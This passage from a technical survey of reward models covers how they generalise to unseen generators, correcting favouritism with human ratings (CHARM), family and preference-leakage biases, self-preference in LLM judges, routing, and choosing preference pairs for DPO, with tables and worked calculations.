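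| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large, labels from the small one | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large, same labels with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Large, original labels of the dataset in the column | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The large model trained on the small one's labels was right 75.7% of the time on familiar data but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above chance. Le and colleagues measured how much of the shortfall on new datasets came from the small model's labels. Averaged over all their tests on new datasets, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.22 percentage points even with that dataset's original labels, and using the small model's labels lowered it by a further 1.15. Better labels for the old data would therefore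 have recovered less than a fifth of the average shortfall.

Anchoring, their remedy, penalises the large model for moving its internal representation of the answers too far from where it started. The training loss becomes

preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the original representation,

with λ set to 0.0001. This reduced the average loss from weak labels to 0.23 points, though it could not remove the loss from changing datasets. It also failed in some cases. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that had supplied its labels.

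The datasets differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of new generators. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both datasets, while GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. A developer can't assume that a new generator will lower the reward model's test score by 5 points, or that the drop will be smaller because only the generator has changed. But the table does show that a good score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a similar score on unfamiliar data.

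### Looking for disagreements

Fresh human judgements are expensive, and many of the pairs in a random sample are easy for every reward model. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, spend the judgements on pairs where reward models disagree most. They first rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B, the discrepancy on a pair of answers is then

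|(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|.

Suppose reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, while reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7. The difference between the two scores is 0.6 for A and −0.3 for B, so the discrepancy between the models is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. A judge sees the pairs of answers with the largest discrepancies, and a reward model gets a point when the judge agrees with it and not with the other model. A Bradley-Terry model turns the points into a ranking of the reward models.

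Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with five answers from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most. This required 450 comparisons, instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the selected pairs, and its choices matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 disputed pairs. The ranking of the reward models hardly changed in five repeats with different prompts and language models, but it was much less stable when pairs were chosen at random.

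The number of judgements needed depends on how many reward models are being compared, not on how many outputs they score. This makes the method attractive for new generators, since a tester can add thousands of their outputs to the search without extra labelling. Luo and colleagues did not separate seen from unseen generators, but a tester could easily restrict the search to outputs from held-out ones.

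The resulting ranking differed a good deal from the one on RewardBench 2. It also conflicts with Zhou and Li's results for the four reward models of about 8 billion parameters that appear in both studies' main results:

| Reward model | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs | Accuracy on pairs in RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1 | 64.7 |
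| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 | 68.0 |

The two newer models, from the V2 series, are the best of the four on RMGAP but the worst on disputed pairs. Luo and colleagues interpret the poor results as a sign that ordinary benchmarks overestimate how well the V2 Llama model handles unfamiliar material. In some of their examples, reward models preferred a short answer and the judge preferred a fuller one.

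The ten reward models' agreement rates average 49.9%, as one would expect if the two models being compared disagree on nearly every selected pair and exactly one of them is right. A rate of 24.9% means that a reward model is usually wrong on the pairs where it disagrees most strongly with the other nine, but it could still be right about most ordinary pairs.

The rescaling may also put reward models that give a few extreme scores at a disadvantage, because it squeezes their other scores together. Such a model's disputed pairs will tend to be ones where the other model's scores are far apart and its own are nearly equal, and it loses a point for ranking a pair wrongly even if the margin was tiny. Replacing scores with percentile ranks before the search would be a simple way to check this.

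Disputed pairs can also serve as training data. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, using the judge's labels, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. It improved most at recognising equally good answers and at mathematics, but its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points. Once a tester has trained on disputed pairs from a generator, that generator is no longer unseen, so the next test needs a new one.

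## Comparing whole models and correcting favouritism

Ranking whole models by average reward is the use most vulnerable to generator offsets. Averaging over more prompts reduces the random error in a model's score but not the offset.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the generators should answer the same prompts, so that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels. They should also use the same sampling temperature, length limit and number of attempts. A generator scored on the best of 16 attempts will look better than an equally good one scored on its first.

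The average can also mislead when a few scores are extreme. Suppose generator A scores 0 on nine answers out of ten and 20 on the tenth, while generator B always scores 1. A has the higher average, 2 against 1, but loses 90% of comparisons. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that this can't happen when each generator's scores stay close to their average. If the scores have a spread of σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the generator with the higher average wins a comparison with probability of at least

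1 − exp(−gap² / 4σ²),

where gap is the difference between the averages. A gap of 3σ guarantees 89% of wins, but a gap of σ guarantees only 22%, so for close contests it is safer to calculate the win rate directly.

These precautions don't remove the offset. Detecting it takes an outside reference, usually human judgements of the same generators.

### CHARM: using human ratings to correct a reward model

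In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Arena's Elo ratings, which are based on visitors' votes, as their reference. They used five reward models to score the answers of 24 language models to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. Models with higher Arena ratings generally got higher rewards, but a few got far higher rewards than their ratings justified. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model tuned on preference data, which sometimes outscored much stronger models.

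The overvalued models had all been preference-tuned. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models whose AlpacaEval answers were published, small preference-tuned models again did much better than their size would suggest. The researchers suspect that common training methods or shared datasets are responsible, in which case the bias favours a whole class of models.

Their correction has four steps.

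1. Convert the Arena ratings into the win rate that people would be expected to give the overvalued model against a reference model:

   P = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference's rating − model's rating) / 400)).

   The SimPO model had a rating of 1216 and the reference, GPT-4o mini, had 1273, so P is 42%.

2. Calculate the win rate that the reward model implies, by averaging sigmoid(model's score − reference's score) over the prompts. The Mismatch Degree compares this rate, Q, with the human one:

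   |Q − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the result ranges from 0 to 1. For one Skywork reward model it was 0.639, which means its scores gave the SimPO model about 79% of wins instead of 42%.

3. Have both models answer 20,000 new prompts, score the answers, and find the constant that brings the implied win rate to P when added to all the overvalued model's scores. Here the constant is negative. In each pair, the answer with the higher corrected score becomes the preferred one.

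4. Train the reward model on these relabelled pairs for one pass. It can then score any output without being told who wrote it.

The Mismatch Degree has no sign, unlike the errors calculated earlier for video generators, so it has to be read alongside the two win rates to see whether a model is overvalued or undervalued.

Zhu and colleagues also trained each reward model on the same pairs with its own uncorrected labels, to separate the effect of the correction from that of extra training. These are the results on RM-Bench:

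| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Average, original | Average, uncorrected labels | Average, corrected labels | Hard part, original | Hard part, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 37.5 | 36.3 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 49.6 | 48.3 |
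| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 |

The correction itself raised Skywork's score by 1.5 points and three other models' scores by between 0.2 and 0.9, but left RM-Mistral's unchanged. Conversation scores improved most, with Skywork's rising from 68.7 to 73.9. Zhu and colleagues conclude that corrected reward models are less affected by style, but three of the five models did worse on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is most misleading.

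The relabelled pairs may explain why. Under Skywork's own labels, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones. After the correction they appeared only 0.6 times as often, and the ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. The SimPO model now loses more often, so the features of its style appear more often in rejected answers. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise emojis instead of ignoring them.

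The method worked well at correcting the favouritism itself. Skywork's Mismatch Degree for the SimPO model fell from 0.639 to 0.03. The win rates of Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which were not used in the correction, also moved closer to the human ones. When Zhu and colleagues used the corrected Skywork model to label pairs for DPO, the policy scored 74.5 on an instruction-following test, compared with 72.3 with the original labels and 72.1 before training.

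The correction also doesn't need frequent updates. Later Arena ratings put the SimPO model at 1278 and GPT-4o mini at 1316, which raises the SimPO model's expected win rate from 42% to 45%. Repeating the procedure with these ratings gave an RM-Bench average of 71.4 instead of 71.5. Correcting four models at once, with a separate constant for each, gave 71.6.

### Why raw Arena votes did not work as well

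Zhu and colleagues also tested a seemingly simpler method, training the reward model on the votes themselves, using a public set of 55,000 Arena comparisons. Skywork's Mismatch Degree fell only to 0.459, so Skywork still gave the SimPO model about 69% of wins. Its RM-Bench average dropped from 69.9 to 60.4.

They explain that such datasets contain few comparisons involving the model that needs correcting, especially if it is a small research model. An Elo rating also uses indirect evidence. If people prefer A to B and B to C, that is some evidence that they would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

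The two methods also differ in how much they change what the reward model has learned. CHARM shifts all of one model's scores equally, so most pairs keep the label implied by the reward model's original scores. Training on votes replaces the reward model's label for each pair with a single visitor's vote. Skywork's safety score fell from 95.9 to 71.7 after training on votes and hardly moved under CHARM, which suggests that training on votes overwrote useful knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a short round of training on votes is a poor way to correct a finished reward model, but not that votes are poor data for training one from the start.

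### What a constant can and cannot repair

The arithmetic is simplest when the score gap is the same on every prompt. Suppose a reward model always scores generator A 1.39 above generator B, which implies that A wins 80% of the time, but people prefer A only 60% of the time. On the log-odds scale the two rates are

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln(4) = 1.39 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.41.

The excess is 0.98. Subtracting it from every gap leaves 0.41, and sigmoid(0.41) is 60%.

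This shortcut corrects too little when the gap varies between prompts, as real gaps do. Suppose the gap is 4.0 on half the prompts and 0.48 on the other half. The implied win rate is still 80%, but subtracting 0.98 lowers it only to 67%, because reducing a gap of 4.0 to about 3.0 barely changes the probability. Lowering the win rate to 60% requires subtracting 1.46. CHARM therefore searches for the constant numerically instead of subtracting one log-odds figure from another.

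A constant makes the number of wins right without making the right outputs win. If people prefer A on 60% of prompts and the corrected reward model also prefers A on 60%, but on prompts unrelated to people's choices, the two agree on only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of pairs. Nor does a constant change the order of A's own outputs, so it has no effect on best-of-N.

The favouritism may also depend on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues sorted their prompts into six categories and found that Skywork's Mismatch Degree for the SimPO model ranged from 0.322 in mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions, so a single constant is too large for some categories and too small for others. Fitting a separate constant for each category raised the RM-Bench average from 71.4 to 72.3. But people's preferences may vary by category too, and an overall Elo rating doesn't give a separate human win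 rate for each category.

Corrections inside the network also have limits. Fein and colleagues reduced several biases, including those about length, by finding the direction for each bias in the reward model's internal state and removing it. They class sensitivity to a language model's style as a bias that is hard to remove this way, because it is entangled with the content of the answer.

Using human ratings to correct a ranking can also be circular. If a developer fits a constant for every model until the win rates match Arena's, the corrected ranking is the same as Arena's, and the reward model has added nothing. Correction is useful only if it carries over to something the ratings don't cover, such as individual outputs or models that people haven't rated. It also reproduces the ratings' faults, including the uneven sampling and private testing that Singh and colleagues documented on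 Arena.

A new model has no human rating, so the developer cannot fit a constant for it. The developer can instead use a reward model already corrected on other models, as Zhu and colleagues did with their two test models. But a new model's style may differ more from the styles of those other models than the two test models' styles did.

A small human study is safer. With 200 comparisons against a well-rated reference, an observed win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or 0.14 in log-odds, which is small enough to detect the excess of 0.98 in the example. An excess of 0.2 would need about 400 comparisons to reach two standard errors. Until such a study exists, a high reward for a small preference-tuned model is particularly suspect.

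### Reward models favour their relatives

A new model's ancestry also gives some indication of how a reward model will score it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour their base model's family, and that training on Tulu preferences adds a separate bias towards Tulu models. The second bias is understandable, since the Tulu preferences include answers from one Tulu model and helped to train another. The researchers had eight generators answer 977 prompts. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers had each one rank the eight answers to each prompt, then averaged each generator's rank over all the prompts.

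The design can't show which reward model is right, since Tulu-based reward models may overrate Tulu or the others may underrate it. It also shows only a tendency to favour related models, and a reward model with that tendency can still rank another family first.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked more closely at what comes from the base model. They had ten leading reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing. They compared two groups of words that psychologists had already classified. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

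For questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based reward models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones.

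The same difference was already present in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. The researchers compared the probability that each language model gave to a word. A plain ratio of probabilities would be dominated by words that neither model would ever write: a word with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other has a log ratio of 6.9. They therefore weighted the ratio by how likely the word is:

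½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p and q are the word's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. On this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model, and "Love" was close to the opposite extreme. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

To test whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork preferences, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mostly close the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward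 models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

The experiments suggest a mechanism for the family lean that Malik and colleagues found. If a reward model gives higher scores to what its base model was already likely to write, it will tend to favour generators that write similar things. More preference data should weaken the effect, but a developer can't assume that a typical dataset will remove it. The experiments used one-word answers, which are far from ordinary outputs, and the controlled runs covered only two kinds of value.

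### Preference leakage through training data

A generator can become related to the scorer without sharing its base model, because many developers train new models on text written by a stronger one. If that stronger model or one of its relatives then judges the new model, it may favour the new model for having picked up its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name and distinguishes three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training text: they can be the same model, one can be trained from the other or on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family.

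In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers created student models by training separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students on two benchmarks.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with the other student's teacher. For one student it is

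(win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) / (average of the two win rates),

and the final score averages this over both students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

For students built on Mistral, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on Qwen showed the same pattern. A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is neutral, because GPT-4o and Llama may share preferences. Both would then favour both students, and the score would not show it.

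Li and colleagues varied the relationship and the training method for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Link between the judge and the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training text | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote it, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| The same, using the original prompts | 19.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote it | 8.9% |
| A more distant model from the same company wrote it | 2.8% |
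| The judge only chose between answers, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

Leakage passes through an intermediate model almost undiminished. This makes it hard to trace, because companies rarely publish where their training text came from. Mixing in human-written text or text from other models reduces the leakage, but the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

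Recognition doesn't seem to explain why the judges favour their students. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The answers do carry traces of which student wrote them, since a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style lowered the score between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score between Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

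A held-out set of human labels reduced favouritism more than the other remedies did. Li and colleagues collected human-judged pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's text. As the judge, GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer more often than it wrongly chose the other, by 17.8 points. Neither a warning in the prompt nor paraphrasing reduced this difference, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with the human labels cut it to 7.3 points.

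All these judges were prompted language models. A reward model trained on their labels would probably learn some of the same preferences, though the study didn't test this. Many pools use labels from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a model trained on GPT-4o's text may score well partly because its training text and the labels share a source.

### When the favoured model really is better

A scorer that favours related models may be right to do so. For example, a strong language model used as a judge will often correctly prefer its own answers to a weaker model's. How often it does this therefore can't establish bias, and neither can a correlation between reward and style, since better models may share a style.

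One remedy is to compare the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts outside judges' scores from the scores a model gives its own answers, and counts only the difference as bias. CHARM makes a similar comparison for whole models, using the judgments of Arena visitors instead. If the outside judges or the visitors share the bias, these comparisons can hide it.

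*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with known answers instead of outside judges, so a model that prefers its own wrong answer is clearly making an error. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that even this needs another control. They first split a judge's overall bias into two parts:

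bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − m).

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, m is the probability it gives to its own answer in those cases, and w is the probability it gives to its own answer when the other is better. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, the overall bias is only 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01, but the judge still chooses its own answer half the time when the other is better. Average win rates, including those behind the Mismatch Degree, can hide errors that cancel in the same way.

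w is not a pure measure of favouritism either, because a model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard and may judge other answers to it badly too. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer as self-preference.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems an average probability of 30.6%, but this was 5.1 points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, and 20.0 points of that remained after the control. More of the bias generally remained in larger models,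 so it doesn't disappear as models improve.

The control may remove some real favouritism, because the replacement answers can come from relatives of the judge. If Qwen2.5 72B favours all Qwen models, part of its family bias would count as ordinary error. For testing reward models, it would be better to use replacements from an unrelated family, then from a related one, and compare the results. For open-ended tasks, whether two answers are "equally wrong" also depends on outside judges, and answers that both lose to the same reference may still differ in quality.

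The experiments on relatives use a different control. Several scorers judge the same texts, so differences in quality can't explain why the scorers disagree. This control works without an answer key, but it doesn't show which scorer is wrong. Comparing matched wrong answers does, but only where someone can establish which answers are wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model favours a new model could combine the two methods by first finding cases where unrelated reward models disagree, then using human judgements or checkable questions on those cases.

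Zhu and colleagues' results for prompted judges illustrate the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 preferred DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, to the SimPO model in 79% of the pairs it decided. Qwen3-8B, from another company, chose DeepSeek-V3 in 77% of cases. Their Mismatch Degrees imply that people would do so about 71% of the time. Because Qwen3-8B exceeds the human rate by nearly as much as R1 does, at most a small part of R1's excess can be favouritism towards a model from its own company.

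### Choosing a model for each prompt

An average reward can also help a service decide which model should answer a given prompt. This is called routing, and it usually aims to save money by sending easy prompts to cheap models. Running every model and scoring the results would cancel the savings, so the router has to predict each model's reward from the prompt alone.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues did this with the averages of 32 scored responses described earlier. They took 4,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, instructions and conversation, and used half for training. For each of five Llama and Gemma models, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's average reward from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its meaning. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

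predicted reward − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much reward the service will give up to save money. The experiments took cost to be proportional to the number of parameters.

A formula can predict rewards accurately and still be poor at routing, because some prompts may get high rewards from every model, and predicting those rewards doesn't help to choose between the models. With the first reward model, predictions explained 39% to 49% of the variation within conversation prompts but only 19% to 34% within mathematics. With two others, they explained 22% to 45% overall, and for a few combinations of model and category they did worse than always guessing the average.

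The differences between models were still predictable enough to be useful. The router gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model or choosing at random. It generally matched or beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. It did about as well as Zooter, an earlier router that trains one network to predict the winner among all the models.

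Using a separate formula for each model makes it easy to add a new one. A router trained on comparisons between every pair of models needs ten sets of comparisons for five models and five more for a sixth. The reward-based router needs only the sixth model's responses and their scores. In tests on pairs of models, it predicted the winner about as well as formulas trained separately for each pair.

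This convenience carries a risk, because the router can start using the new model without anyone first comparing it with the others. If the reward model overrates the new model by 0.5, the router will send it too many prompts, because in the formula this has the same effect as lowering the model's cost by 0.5/λ. This error could not be detected in the main experiments, because the same reward model guided the router and scored the results. One of the three reward models gave most of the wins in some categories to a single generator, and its scores alone are not enough to tell whether that generator deserved them.

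Hasanaliyev and colleagues also tested the router on 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It did better than Zooter and nearly as well as the rule that was given each question's category. This is good evidence that performance can be predicted from the prompt, because scoring against an answer key doesn't favour any model. For open-ended prompts, a service could adjust each model's predicted reward before choosing, by subtracting a constant for that model fitted to human comparisons. It could also send a small random share of prompts to two models and ask users which answer they prefer, which would supply human comparisons for a new model from its first day.

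## Using the reward model to label new preference data

An inflated score makes a router send some prompts to the wrong model. If a developer trains a new model on inflated scores, the new model learns the error.

To label new preference data, developers choose prompts, sample several outputs for each, score them, form pairs, filter the pairs and train on those that remain. The recipe in *T-pro 2.0* is typical. Its developers sampled 16 answers from the policy for each of 100,000 instructions and scored them with a reward model trained on the outputs of many generators. They then made one DPO pair per instruction from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

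### Choosing the prompts

Developers often use the reward model to discard poor prompts before labelling starts. T-pro's developers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of examples from each source dataset. Filtering each dataset separately avoids comparing mathematics scores with conversation scores, for example, but the arbitrary constant in the scores can still differ between prompts in the same dataset. If the reward model scores a topic too low, filtering will also remove too many examples on that topic.

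He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested filtering prompts by how much the scores of their answers varied. They collected answers from 17 generators, had a prompted language model score them from 0 to 9, and trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on 30,000 pairs per run. Training on prompts where the scores of five models' answers had a variance of 1.5 or less produced better policies than training on prompts with a variance above 3, with gains of up to 4.6 points on a single benchmark. He, Zhang and colleagues think models learn finer distinctions from the low-variance prompts. These prompts can still provide useful pairs. For example, scores of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance of 1.3, but the best and worst answers are three points apart.

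### Whose outputs to sample

The outputs can come from the policy itself or from other models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared the two sources while testing QRPO, a training method that uses scores directly instead of pairs. The researchers used ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, as the labeller and trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. Some runs used the answers already in a dataset. In others, the starting policy wrote new answers, and the researchers paired the best and worst of six or ranked two chosen at random.

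Whether methods did better with the dataset's answers or the policy's own depended on the dataset. Most did best when trained on Magpie-Air's answers, which came from a stronger model than the starting policies. With UltraFeedback's prompts, most did best when trained on the policy's own answers. The reason is that the two datasets' answers differed in how useful they were for training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Magpie-Air's preferred answers raised a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.1% to 23.0%, while fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's lowered it to 9.8%.

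The best choice of training data also depended on the KL penalty. With a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.1), QRPO did better when trained on the policy's own outputs, provided there were enough of them to estimate how each score ranked. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.003), it did better when trained on Magpie-Air's stronger answers. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to its existing outputs, so it probably gains little from examples it can hardly imitate.

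He and colleagues recommend mixing answers from the policy with answers from other models, and they scored four of each for every prompt. However, a pair that compares the policy's answer with another model's is a cross-generator pair, so a generator offset can determine its label. A developer can avoid this risk and still get variety by sampling from several generators but pairing only outputs from the same one.

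### Choosing and testing the scorer

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful labels. He et al. compared labels from a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which scored 94.3 on the original RewardBench, with labels from a prompted Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 84.0. The policy trained on Llama's labels scored an average of 1.4 points higher than the one trained on Skywork's.

Simple prompts for the labeller worked best. The trained policy averaged 43.5 when the labeller scored one answer at a time, 41.5 when it saw two answers together, and 40.3 when it also had detailed guidelines and had to explain its choice. These results come from only one starting policy, which scored 34.0. He and colleagues suspect that seeing two answers at once overloads the labeller and that detailed guidelines narrow its judgement. By contrast, notes on what a good answer needed had helped Skywork-Reward-V2's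 human annotators.

Malik and colleagues found that language models prompted to rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several the same rating. Tied answers can't form a labelled pair. Ordinary reward models seldom have this problem because their scores rarely tie.

T-pro's developers tested reward models on the task they would be used for. A language model wrote eight answers to each question in a Russian version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Each reward model picked the best and worst of the eight answers, and the benchmark's judge, another language model, assessed both.

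| Reward model | Win rate of its best answers | Win rate of its worst answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro's own, 32 billion parameters | 92.7 | 70.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 89.1 | 74.4 | 14.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 77.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual | 85.9 | 84.9 | 1.0 |

All five average between 0.66 and 0.71 on the Russian translation of RewardBench 2, so that benchmark would not have revealed the poor result in the last row. Pairing the outputs that the Nemotron model scored best and worst would have given close to random preference labels on this material. T-pro's reward model may have had an advantage, because it learned from a language model's judgements and another language model judged the test. Still, the test is quick and needs no human labels, and a developer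 can run it on the same policy that will supply the outputs.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

Choosing the highest score selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality. Suppose that the outputs for a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages

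1.16 × 1.41 = 1.64.

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so they also contribute equally to the top score. The chosen output's true quality averages only 0.82 above the mean, and error adds another 0.82 to its score. A perfect labeller would choose outputs whose quality averages 1.16 above the mean.

The same happens in reverse at the bottom. Best-against-worst selection therefore exaggerates the gap between the two outputs, which appear to be 3.29 apart but are really 1.64 apart. The label is still usually right, since the rejected output is actually better in about 8% of these pairs, compared with 25% of random pairs.

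With 200 samples instead of five, the top score rises to about 3.9 and the true quality of the chosen output to about 1.9. More samples help, although half of the apparent gain is error. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If the reward model occasionally gives a hugely inflated score to a strange answer, 200 samples are much more likely than five to include such an answer.

### How far apart the two outputs should be

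In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of answers sampled per prompt from 5 to 200. They used ArmoRM to label answers from four policies, then trained each policy with DPO on its best and worst answers. More samples did not steadily improve the results, and Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse.

They then chose answers by their position in each prompt's distribution of 200 scores. They marked seven points: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Each pair of points gave one dataset, for a total of 21 datasets and 84 trained policies. Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below was usually best. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 points more than the usual method of pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing answers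 two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean gave 34.6%.

The training loss was lowest for best-against-worst pairs, which Xiao and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so obviously bad that training the policy to reject it does little to correct the policy's usual mistakes.

The paper's practical rule is to use the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. With this rule, performance improved with more samples, up to a point, and a check with a Skywork reward model supported this. The paper describes the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. Avoiding the extreme bottom is therefore probably more important than hitting an exact point.

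This seems to conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' finding that the widest plausible gaps work best. But they chose among 30 outputs, one from each of 30 generators, whereas Xiao and colleagues could select outputs much further into the tail of a single policy's distribution. He and colleagues also favour moderate gaps, of two or three points on their 0-to-9 scale. Their improvements to pair selection, which also considered absolute scores and the mixture of sources, added 2.5 points to their average, compared with 1.8 from better scoring and 1.1 from better prompts.

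Pairs with very small score gaps give poor results everywhere, including for images. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers scored four images per prompt with a reward model called ImageReward and trained the generator with DPO on different selections of pairs. Training on the pairs with the widest gap improved the generator, while training on those with the narrowest gap made it worse. If four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, three of the six possible pairs compare images with nearly equal scores. DPO is given only a winner and a loser from each pair, not the size of the gap.

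### What same-generator pairs don't cancel

Pairing a policy's own outputs cancels its offset but not a preference for length, because the two answers usually have different lengths.

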